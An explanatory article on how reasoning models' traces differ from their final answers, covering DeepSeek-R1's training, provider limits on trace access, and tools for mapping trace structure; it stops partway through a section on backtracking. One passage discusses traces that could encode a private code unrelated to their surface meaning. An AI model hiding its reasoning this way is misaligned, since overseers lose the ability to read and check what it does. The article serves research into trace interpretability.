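# How the reasoning traces of AI models differ from their final answers

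## The trace and the final answer: two texts from one model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working, called a trace, before it gives a final answer, which is the text meant for the user. The final answer is usually short and orderly, and it contains the result that a grader can mark, such as a number or a chosen option. The trace is longer and much less tidy. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning from its reasoning models (a token is a word or a piece of one).

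Before reasoning models existed, users could get a language model to write intermediate steps by including a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Researchers called these steps a chain of thought. Some papers still call the trace a long chain of thought, and others call it a thinking trajectory. Developers now train models to write the steps without being asked and separate them from the final answer, so one request produces two texts.

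### A constructed example

The 24 game is simple enough that the trace and the final answer can both be shown in full. The player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. No model wrote the trace below, which is a constructed example for the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8.

1. 8 × 3 or 4 × 6 would do.
2. 8 × 4 = 32.
3. 32 − 8 = 24.
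4. The 7 is unused, so no.
5. Suppose I make 3 from 4, 7 and 8.
6. 7 − 4 = 3 leaves an 8; try something else.
7. Make 6 from 7, 8 and 8.
8. 8 × 4 = 32, too big.
9. 8/8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6.
10. 6 × 4 = 24, all used.
11. Check again: yes.

The final answer is only this: (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24.

Each numbered line here counts as one step. Researchers divide real traces differently, some by clause and others by sentence or paragraph, so a step count means little without the rule used to divide the trace.

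Step 5 opens a branch, a line of reasoning that starts from one of several possible assumptions or approaches. Step 6 drops that branch, and step 7 resumes from the list of targets in step 1. Giving up a step or a branch and resuming from an earlier point is called backtracking. Backtracking was a mistake here because the branch was viable, meaning that it could still lead to a correct solution. Step 6 tries only one way of making 3, but 4 + 7 − 8 is also 3, and (4 + 7 − 8) × 8 = 24. Starting with 8 × 4 = 32, which looks like a failure in steps 2 and 8, can also lead to a solution, since 7 × 8 − 32 = 24 uses every number once. The dead branch, the one that can no longer lead to a solution, begins only at step 3, where the player has already made 24 but still has a 7 to use.

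The trace also contains two kinds of checking. Step 4 is a local check, which tests a recent step before the model has a result. Step 11 is a whole-solution check, which goes over the solution again once there is a result, though here it adds only the word "yes". Step 8 repeats step 2 where it isn't relevant, because step 7 was about 7, 8 and 8.

None of this appears in the final answer. Someone who reads only the answer can verify it in a few seconds but can't tell that there were two other solutions close to it.

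Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, a paper about scoring the steps of traces, that real traces and answers differ in much the same way. Traces often branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions, while final answers are linear and polished and rarely do these things. They also found that traces have weaker global coherence, which is how well all the steps of a text fit together into one argument, rather than how well each step fits the one before it.

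### One loop, two texts

The trace and the answer come out of the same loop. The model takes in all the text so far and computes how probable each possible next token is; the software draws one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one run of the model and $\oplus$ means "append". A single run can do only a limited amount of computation, and nothing passes from one run to the next except the text. (Models do cache intermediate values, but only values that they could recompute from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, may add one word every ten seconds, and loses all memory of the work after each interval. Such a person would have to write partial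 results down, since whatever is not on the board is gone.

The loop only adds text, so when the model finds in step 4 of the 24 example that step 3 was useless, it cannot erase step 3. It can only write a correction below the failed attempt. This explains some of the clutter in traces and why a clean version has to be a second text.

Software separates the trace from the final answer by looking for markers that the model writes, and sends the two texts to different places. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes a tag labelled "think" before the trace and a closing tag after it. OpenAI's gpt-oss writes a marker that opens a channel named "analysis", and later another that opens a channel named "final". Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that the text between the markers is of the same kind as the answer. The model learns in training to keep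 its working separate, but it does not always do so. Ronacher reports that some older models, with the trace switched off, put their working into calls to a command-line tool instead. In one program that he describes, the software switches the trace off by writing the closing tag itself, and the model carries on from there with the answer.

Zou and colleagues give a compact notation for the order of events. Let $x$ be the question, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ the steps of the trace and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ the steps of the final answer. Then

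$$s_t \sim f(x, s_{<t}), \qquad a_t \sim f(x, s, a_{<t})$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", $f$ is the model, and $s_{<t}$ stands for all the steps before step $t$. So the model draws each step of the trace from the question and the trace so far. It draws each step of the answer from the question, the entire trace, and the answer so far. (Giving both texts the same number of steps, $T$, is a modelling assumption. The same paper describes traces as lengthy and answers as concise.)

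The two formulas are asymmetric because the model writes the trace before there is any answer to consult, but writes the answer after all of $s$, including any wrong turns. The notation doesn't specify how much of $s$ the answer uses.

In the basic case, the model writes the trace first and the answer second. OpenAI warns developers that a request with a low token limit can therefore run out of tokens during the trace, in which case they pay for the reasoning but receive no answer. OpenAI's newer models can vary this order by writing visible text before the trace and between stretches of it, and they can reason again between calls to outside tools.

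### How training pulls the two texts apart

If one loop produces both texts, the difference between them has to come from training. Developers often combine a few methods. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which makes it more likely to write similar text. Distillation is fine-tuning on text that another model wrote, in this case traces together with final answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the result is correct.

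DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented case. Guo, Yang and colleagues first described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a version titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement. The team trained two models that are useful to compare.

The team trained the earlier model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because these often leave out reflection and verification, as final answers do. In a short template, they told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags, and neither assessed the reasoning itself.

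For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and that all 16 use the tags properly. Each correct response then gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because $A_i$ applies to the whole response, a pointless detour in a correct response gets the same credit as the decisive step. This is probably the simplest reason why traces keep their detours. An outcome reward can separate detours from useful steps only over many responses, and only if detours tend to occur in responses with wrong results.

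During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one trace that the team published, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait", and starts over from the original equation. But the traces were hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese, perhaps because the base model had been trained mostly on text in those two languages. The final answers were no better for a reader, since they gave only the result without explanation, which was all the reward required.

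R1 was meant to make both texts fit for users. Its training began with a few thousand readable examples, which the team built from R1-Zero's output by keeping responses with a correct result and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. Because R1-Zero's answers contained no explanation, the team also had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write a proper solution from each trace. According to the *Nature* supplement, the team instructed DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to the trace, add no new reasoning, show the key steps, be concise, avoid colloquial language, and never use the phrase "thought process". The clean answers R1 first learned from were therefore edited-down traces.

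The team then used reinforcement learning again, this time with an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, barely changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores. Next, the team collected around 600,000 correct responses from the partly trained model and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned on the combined set, which they also used to distil R1 into smaller models.

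The last stage deliberately treated the two texts differently. For general requests, a reward model (a model that scores responses) scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, because Guo and colleagues wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Harmlessness was scored separately, on the trace and the summary together. During this stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Most of the change was in the text that users read, although the stage also included reasoning problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on general requests.

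One of the fine-tuning examples in the supplement shows the two texts side by side. The problem asks for a whole number $n$ such that the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

is also a whole number, where the $a_k$ are positive and add up to 17. The trace opens with a picture: each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the triangles join into a path from the origin to the point (17, $n^2$). It then notes that the segments cannot simply merge into one, and turns to calculus. Calculus gives a minimum of $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. The next line doubts this as "too simplified" and goes through the derivation again in five numbered points. After some factoring the trace arrives at $n = 12$, and it puts 12 back into the formula to confirm that the sum is 145.

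The final answer gives the calculus and the factoring in order, and leaves out the doubt, the five points and the confirmation. It still mentions triangles and a "total vertical distance" from the geometric picture, which is odd because it then minimises by calculus. The picture alone was enough to solve the problem. The shortest path between two points is a straight line, and the $a_k$ are free to put every segment on that line, so the minimum is the line's length, $\sqrt{17^2 + n^4}$. The calculus reached the same expression many lines later. As at step 6 of the 24 game, the model abandoned an approach in its trace that would have worked.

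R1's traces are a poor guide to the style that reinforcement learning produces on its own. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 often writes "I" because the team thought users would find it more engaging. The team acknowledges that R1's vivid style mainly reflects their own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

### What each text has to do

Levy and colleagues give a general reason to expect the trace and the answer to differ. Developers train the answer to be something that a person or another program can interpret as the solution. The tokens of the trace only have to help produce a good answer, and where training rewards only the result, they may take any form that does so. Levy and colleagues call the trace a state, like the contents of a computer's memory halfway through a calculation. It holds the information required for the next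 run of the model, but does not have to record how the earlier runs arrived at it.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones by a fixed formula. A program that computes the sixth number might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five values to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain the result because it doesn't contain the formula. A second program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten to each value before writing it and subtracting ten after reading it. This program would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would get every value wrong.

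This argument is about what is possible, though the paper also cites supporting experiments, including some in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still gave accurate answers. But it also notes that language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may incline them to use words in the trace with their usual meanings. If so, a private code would be possible but uncommon.

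DeepSeek's two models only partly fit the argument. R1-Zero's traces had to serve nothing but the result, as Levy and colleagues describe, but its answers were hardly written for a reader either. R1's answers were written for a reader, but by then the team had also put its traces through a style edit, a language reward and a harmlessness check. How much the two texts differ in purpose therefore depends on what a developer rewards in each. The argument gives a reason why traces can be untidy, but it doesn't predict what form the untidiness will take, and how untidy they are has to be measured.

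### Who can read the trace

Users of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, can read the whole trace. Even so, OpenAI advises developers not to show end users gpt-oss's analysis channel, which contains the trace, because its text does not meet the safety standards of the final channel. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward, by contrast, covered both the trace and the final answer.

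The large closed providers show less of the trace. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not release the raw traces of its hosted models and gives summaries only to developers who request them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw trace and gives preventing misuse as a reason. Developers can instead get a summary written by a different model, though it is off by default on Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models. Customers of both companies still pay for every token of the trace. Google also offers summaries of what its *Gemini thinking* calls the model's raw thoughts.

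Some of these companies used to show more of the trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Google made a similar change to Gemini, and developers who had used the raw traces to debug their programs objected. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

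A summary is a weak substitute for the full trace when studying how traces are built. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary can do that and still omit a repeated check or a two-line branch. A fair summary of the 24 example might include some attempts with 8 × 4 and then the 6 made from 7, 8 and 8, but it would probably omit step 6, where the model dropped a good line of reasoning.

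## How the structure of a trace is measured

Zou and colleagues distinguish reasoning traces from final answers by two features of the traces, branching and weaker global coherence. They illustrate both with worked examples but do not count how often either occurs. One example is a problem about a trapezoid cut into two regions whose areas are in the ratio 2:3. In the trace, the model calculates both base lengths, then considers whether the ratio might be a typo for 3:2. It solves that version too, gets a base of length −175, and drops the branch.

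Weak global coherence is harder to pinpoint. In another example, the task is to find the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors connected in series. The trace first combines the errors contributed by each capacitor by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 4.33 picofarads. It then adds the two errors directly, gets 6, and continues with that value without addressing the disagreement. Each calculation makes sense locally, but the two use different rules for combining errors. The final answer uses the derivatives from the first attempt but adds the errors directly, as in the second, to get 6 picofarads. The other value does not appear in it.

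### A count of both texts

To find out how common such differences are, researchers have to label the steps of a trace and its final answer in the same way. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) did this in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*. Bloom's taxonomy, which comes from education research, sorts thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Restating a number from the question counts as remembering, calculating as applying, and checking a result as evaluating.

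The researchers gave 3,138 mathematics problems to seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models distilled from it, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school problems), GSM-hard (the same kind with larger numbers) and MATH500 (competition problems). Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, divided the models' output into steps wherever the kind of thinking changed, and labelled each step.

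Two people then independently labelled 1,633 of the steps. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 between the two people, and 0.92 and 0.91 between each of them and the language model. These figures cover only the labels. One author checked the division into steps by reading through 50 samples.

Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but only 5.4% in the final answers. Applying rose from 33.9% to 44.9%, and remembering roughly doubled to 27.8%. So the answers mostly stated facts and calculated with them, and included little of the checking. Because the traces were also longer than the answers, the number of evaluating steps must have fallen even more sharply than their share.

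This result covers only worked solutions, because every model received a prompt to solve the problem "step by step". Answers that gave only the result, like those of R1-Zero, would have a very different profile. Phi-4-reasoning is also unusual among the seven models. It often ends its trace by repeating the answer it is about to give and the format it should use, and 28.4% of its trace steps count as remembering, compared with 9% to 14% for the others.

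The labels also show where each kind of step tends to fall in a trace. In most of the models, remembering and understanding are concentrated at the start, applying dominates the middle, and evaluating rises towards the end, where it makes up about half of all steps in the Qwen3 models. But a label such as "evaluating" doesn't record which step the model is judging, or whether the model then goes back and tries something else. So Zoumpoulidi and colleagues give good evidence that answers leave out most of the checking, but only indirect evidence about branching and coherence.

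*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison, but between reasoning models and ordinary language models. Ordinary models spend most of their response carrying out a solution and rarely go back, while reasoning models often move back and forth between exploring and checking. A reasoning model's trace therefore differs from an ordinary model's response in much the same way that it differs from the reasoning model's own final answer. However, comparing different models can't show what any one model leaves out of its final answer.

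### Counting words

The remaining methods use only the trace. The one that takes the least compute is counting words that suggest reflection, as the DeepSeek team did when they tracked "wait", "mistake" and "check" during R1-Zero's training. Counting words requires no second model and works on any number of traces.

The counts are hard to interpret, though. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports length-adjusted counts for two sets of tasks. In one set, traces that led to a wrong result had more hedging words per 1,000 characters than traces that led to a correct one. In the other set, there was no clear difference. The density of self-corrections wasn't clearly linked to correctness in either set.

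Word counts also miss checks that use none of the usual checking words, such as step 4 in the 24 example ("The 7 is unused, so no"). A count of "wait" doesn't show what the model went back to. Finding that out requires arranging the steps by which earlier steps they build on.

### Paragraph trees

The 24 example is short enough to arrange by hand. Each line below builds on the line it is indented under:

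- Start: 4, 7, 8 and 8, with two targets, 8 × 3 and 4 × 6 (step 1)
  - 8 × 4 = 32, leaving 7 and 8 (step 2, repeated at step 8)
    - 32 − 8 = 24, leaving 7 (step 3, rejected at step 4)
  - Make 3 from 4, 7 and 8 (step 5)
    - 7 − 4 = 3, leaving 8 and 8 (step 6)
  - Make 6 from 7, 8 and 8 (step 7)
    - 8/8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6, leaving 4 (step 9)
      - 6 × 4 = 24, nothing left (step 10, confirmed at step 11)

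This is a tree, the simplest kind of reasoning graph, which shows the steps of a trace and the relations between them. It has three branches, and only the third leads to the answer. A tree of the final answer, (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24, would be a single line.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, automated the drawing of such trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree. It works in five stages:

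1. A language model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. The tool cuts the trace into pieces at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
3. The language model matches each piece to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It labels how each piece relates to the one before: continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. The tool builds the tree from the sketch numbers. A piece that belongs to a later step than the previous piece goes underneath it. Otherwise, the tool returns to the most recent piece one level above the new one and starts a branch there.

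The pieces are roughly paragraphs. The tool finds them by looking for cue phrases, so it can miss a change of direction that has no such phrase. Depth in the tree shows how far the model has got through the sketch, which is not quite the same as what a step logically depends on. A repeated thought also gets a new place in the tree, so 8 × 4 = 32 would appear twice in the 24 example and look like new exploration the second time.

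*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles repetition better by keeping two records. The first is a tree of partial solutions, much like the one above, in which each partial solution is linked to the one it requires. The second is the order in which the model visits them, with each move labelled as calculation, verification or backtracking. When the model returns to an earlier partial solution, the tree stays the same and the move is added to the second record.

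In one example, three models solve a 24 game with 3, 11, 11 and 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes straight to (3 − 11/11) × 12 and stops, while Grok 3 Mini Beta does the same and then verifies the solution. DeepSeek-R1 first tries ((11 + 11) − 3) + 12, which is 31, and backtracks. It then tries (11 + 11) + 12/3, which is 26, and backtracks again. It later finds the same solution as the others, so a grader who sees only the results would score all three alike.

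Zeng and colleagues calculate six measures from the two records, including the number of distinct solutions tried, the share of attempts that succeed, the share of moves that are verification, and the share of attempts made after the first correct one. In the constructed example, the model tries three solutions, one succeeds, and no new attempt follows it. Another measure, forgetting, is the share of traces in which the model calculates its way back to an end point of the tree it had already reached. Step 8 would probably not count as forgetting, because 8 × 4 = 32 lies partway along a branch.

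Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, extracts both the tree and the moves from each trace. On the 24 game, its trees and moves scored 0.94 for similarity to human annotations, where 1 is a perfect match. On MATH-500, human reviewers accepted about 80% of its first attempts. Mistakes in about one tree in five are tolerable for averages over many traces, but they make conclusions about any single trace risky.

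### Graphs with labelled relations

A paragraph of a trace often has more than one function. Step 6 of the 24 example contains both a calculation and a change of plan in one line. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, therefore divide traces by sentence, and split a sentence further when its clauses have different functions. They also allow a step to build on several earlier steps, which a tree cannot represent. The result is a graph in which every connection runs from an earlier step to a later one.

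Their scheme has eight types of step: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A ninth label marks the user's prompt. Fourteen types of connection link the steps. For example, "infer" connects a premise to its result, "verify" connects a step to a plan to check that step, "backtrack" connects a plan to the plan that replaces it, and "attack" connects a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

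Four of the authors tested the scheme by hand on 31 traces, with two people on each trace. Their agreement, again corrected for chance but measured here with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for connections. Lee and colleagues point out that neither LCoT2Tree nor ReJump had this sort of test, so it is less clear that two people would draw the same paragraph tree.

They then had language models annotate 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. Compared with the hand-made annotations, the automatic labels scored 0.865 for steps but only 0.646 for connections (F1 scores, which account for both missed items and false alarms and have a maximum of 1). When the authors instead corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand, the score for connections was 0.869. The second method favors the automatic labels, because people correcting a draft tend to leave doubtful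 cases as they are. The lower score is probably the safer guide to how well the annotations of the 1,260 traces record which steps build on which.

The graphs vary widely in size. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps on AIME problems, while the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 29 on a task that asks for arguments on a debating motion. But the number of connections per step always stayed between 1.3 and 2.0, so even in a very long trace, a typical step draws directly on only one or two earlier ones.

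To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets, each consisting of two steps and the connection between them, for example a reasoning step linked by "verify" to a plan. They measured how far apart two models' triplet frequencies were, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.083 between the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, but only 0.010 between the corresponding reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Separate teams trained the two reasoning models, starting from different models and perhaps with no training data in common.

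The traces grouped mainly by whether the problem was mathematics, science or debate, and less by which model produced them. Training for correct results may push different models towards the same habits, which would help explain this, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. It also covers only pairs of neighbouring steps. Two traces could contain the same mix of triplets and still differ in global coherence, just as two essays can use the same kinds of sentence and differ in whether they add up to an argument.

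The scheme records that a model reversed or contradicted an earlier statement, but not whether it was right to do so. Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether steps were valid. They needed these judgments for their results on checking and on errors that never reach the answer. In a logic puzzle, a program can do part of this judging.

### Claim graphs and the efficiency measure η

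Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 21 grid puzzles, including Sudoku, each with software that contains the rules and the solution. They analysed traces for one of them, Tents, in which the player places tents beside trees so that no two tents touch and each row and column has a given number of tents. A language model and a set of text patterns extract every claim from a trace, such as that a certain cell holds a tent. The software checks the claims against the puzzle. A second language model identifies the earlier claims that each claim follows from, which gives the connections of the graph.

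The software skips claims that depend on how far the grid has been filled in, which made up less than 15% of the claims on average for every model and puzzle size. It also doesn't check any of the connections. When the authors inspected 200 inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the rest lacked a premise.

Their main measure, reasoning-flow efficiency or η, describes how concentrated a trace's reasoning is. One unit of "flow" starts out shared equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim passes its flow on, in equal parts, to the claims that follow from it. Adding up what passes through each claim $v$ and dividing by the total for all claims gives its share, $p(v)$. The spread of these shares is their entropy:

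$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Efficiency is then

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that fully determines the puzzle's solution. $H$ is greatest, at $\log|V|$, when every claim has the same share, and η is then 0. For η to be 1, $H$ would have to fall to $\log|C^*|$, as if all the flow were spread evenly over just as many claims as the solution needs.

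Suppose that a graph has three claims and that one of them is the whole solution, so $|C^*| = 1$ and $\log|C^*| = 0$. If two premises lead to one conclusion, each premise starts with half a unit of flow, and both halves reach the conclusion. The flows are ½, ½ and 1, which add up to 2, so the shares are ¼, ¼ and ½. With logarithms to base 2, $H$ is 1.5 and $\log 3$ is about 1.585. This gives η = (1.585 − 1.5)/1.585, or about 0.05. The other ways of arranging three claims can be worked out in the same way:

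| Arrangement of three claims | Shares of flow | η |
|---|---|---|
| Two premises lead to one conclusion | ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.05 |
| One premise leads to two conclusions | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0.05 |
| A straight chain, each claim following from the last | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 |
| Three unconnected claims | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 |

The last two rows are surprising because a single path has the highest possible entropy under Berdoz and colleagues' formula. Their description says the opposite, that low entropy means reasoning concentrated on a single path and high entropy means reasoning scattered across many claims. A flawless chain of a hundred deductions would have an η of 0, the same as a hundred unrelated remarks. The score rises when flow gathers on a few claims that many lines of reasoning lead into or out of. That may still suit Tents, where placing a tent often means combining several clues, but it would be a poor measure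 of a proof that runs straight from start to finish.

With that caveat, η measures something that length does not. Across 85 solved Tents puzzles by DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B, its correlation with the number of tokens was −0.05, effectively zero, while its correlation with the share of the graph that supports the solution was 0.55. It also tended to be higher when more of the claims were correct (0.33) and when the first error came later (0.28). Longer traces mainly had more checking relative to the claims that supported the solution. η also distinguished two traces in which the same model solved the same puzzle, one with a compact graph and the other with a sprawling one.

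However, η tracks accuracy less closely than simpler measures do. The proportion of correct claims correlated at −0.67 with the number of claims and −0.58 with the number of tokens, both stronger than its correlation with η. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the correlations with length to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce longer traces and more mistakes. Part of the correlation with length remains among puzzles of the same size, but those can also differ in difficulty.

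They also compared 10 failed traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of matching sizes. Average η was 0.055 in the failures and 0.127 in the successes, and the failed graphs had about 50% more claims, but ten failures are too few to support a firm conclusion. These η values exclude claims that simply state the solution. In a separate test that included them, η was between 0.82 and 0.95, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

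### Tracking which branches can still succeed

A graph of claims can show that a model left a branch, and the puzzle software can show whether its claims were true, but neither shows whether the branch could still have worked. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracking the state of the problem after every step. In the 24 game, the state is the set of numbers still available.

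A language model reads each step and assigns it one of seven operations. A step can derive a result, open a branch by assuming something, verify a result, prune a branch, confirm an answer, restate a result, or do none of these. The model also records the content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same fact. An ordinary program then replays the operations to build a tree and tests at each point whether a correct solution is still reachable. In the 24 game, it does this by arithmetic on the remaining numbers. The language model is used only to label the steps and record their content, and its labels matched reference labels on at least 89% of steps in every task.

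Applying this test by hand to the tree above shows which branches could still reach 24, which the other methods do not. The plan to make 3 from 4, 7 and 8 is viable, but the only attempt at it, 7 − 4 = 3, is a dead end because 3, 8 and 8 cannot make 24. When the model moves on at step 7, it abandons both the failed attempt and the viable plan. Whether the switch counts as a mistake depends on which of the two the program treats as abandoned.

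Li and colleagues compared this approach with the usual shortcut of searching for words such as "alternatively". Half of the steps that the word search flagged as premature switches left a branch that was no longer viable, so the model was right to move on. ARBOR did slightly better than the word search. Experts reviewing the flagged steps confirmed only 32% of ARBOR's premature switches, compared with 27% of those found by the word search. ARBOR found 71% of all the confirmed cases, and the word search found 62%. Readers can seldom tell from the text of a trace whether an abandoned branch was viable, so the researchers had to show the experts the path that ARBOR had tracked.

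The method gave clearer results about overall shape. In ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, a typical failing trace is one long chain of deductions that splits at a few assumptions. In the 24 game, it is a set of short attempts that all branch from the same starting numbers. In PlanBench, where the model plans a sequence of actions, it is a chain that hardly branches. This fits ReasoningFlow's finding that the task affects a trace's shape more than the model does. The 24 game is convenient for examples, but its traces branch far more from the start than those of some other tasks.

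ARBOR is precise, but its scope is narrow. The program needs a task with checkable answers and a limited number of possible moves, which rules out most mathematical proofs and open-ended work. Li and colleagues also tuned the reading stage to the Qwen3 family of models, and their main results, including the effect of each kind of failure, come from Qwen3-8B.

### Predicting correctness from structure

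If the structure of a trace matters to the result, it should help predict whether the result is correct. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five reasoning models and four sets of questions. For each set they collected 1,000 responses with correct results and 1,000 with wrong ones, so that random guessing would be right half the time. They gave one classifier only the length of each response and another its tree.

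Predictions based on length alone were correct in 67% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. Using the tree raised this to between 71% and 77%, an average gain of 5.6 percentage points. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, a test across many academic subjects, at 7 to 15 points. On coding problems it was under 2 points for every model and almost zero for DeepSeek-R1. Over-branching, in which a trace opens too many alternatives, was among the patterns associated with wrong results.

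Some of the tree classifier's gain over the length classifier may come from its stronger method. It was a neural network that could pick up complicated patterns, while the length classifier was a simple formula with one input. Even if the whole gain came from the tree's shape, length would still appear to carry most of the predictive information, with shape adding a modest amount.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found the same with their Bloom labels, also on balanced data. They scored predictions by the chance that a correct solution ranks above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Length alone scored 0.613. Adding the share of each level and the transitions between levels raised the score to 0.676, but raised prediction accuracy only from 62.3% to 63.1%. The transition most strongly linked to correct solutions was from applying (doing a calculation) to evaluating (judging it). Traces that went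 back and forth between analysing and evaluating were more often wrong.

Higher figures exist but are harder to interpret. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) built trees from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B traces on coding tasks and predicted correctness with up to 89% accuracy. Its classifiers also used the wording of the trace and labels for the type of each step, so the accuracy is not due to the tree's shape alone. Accuracy also depends on how often the model is correct. On the simplest tasks in one of the paper's benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 was correct 94% of the time, so always guessing "correct" would score 94% there.

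Li and colleagues report that ARBOR's failure counts improve on a prediction from length and task more than five simpler signals combined do. But ARBOR uses knowledge of the solution to decide what counts as a failure. One of its categories is committing to an answer that contradicts the task or the model's own results, which is close to saying that the answer is wrong. The counts are therefore useful for explaining errors after the fact, but less convincing as evidence that structure alone predicts them.

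None of these studies shows that changing the shape of a trace would change its answer. A hard problem can cause both heavy branching and a wrong answer, and balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't rule this out.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, chiefly the DeepSeek and Qwen families, because researchers can read their full traces. The older studies also include a few closed models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks are mostly mathematics, puzzles, science questions and code, where a grader can mark the result. The newest closed models may reason more concisely. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is shorter and branches less than that of its peers, but reaches a similar depth.

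## Branching and backtracking

When a model backtracks, it may be abandoning either a mistake or good work. Counting backtracks doesn't distinguish the two, so it is useful to follow one correction from start to finish before asking whether corrections help.

### The parts of a correction

Lee and colleagues give an example from a chemistry question, in which a model calculates the molecular weight of an ethoxy group, OCH₂CH₃. It first writes 31, followed by a question mark. It then writes "Wait", recalculates the weight as 16 + 29 = 45, and chooses option A. The first value is the weight of a smaller group, OCH₃, so the model probably left out one carbon and two hydrogens.

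In this correction, the model makes a step, expresses doubt about it, tests it, replaces it, and resumes from the replacement. Lee and colleagues' graphs can record each part. A remark such as "I'm not sure" is a reflection, and a link marked "positive", "uncertain" or "negative" connects it to the step it refers to. The "verify" and "attack" links record the test and the replacement. If the model drops a whole approach rather than a single value, a "backtrack" link records the change.

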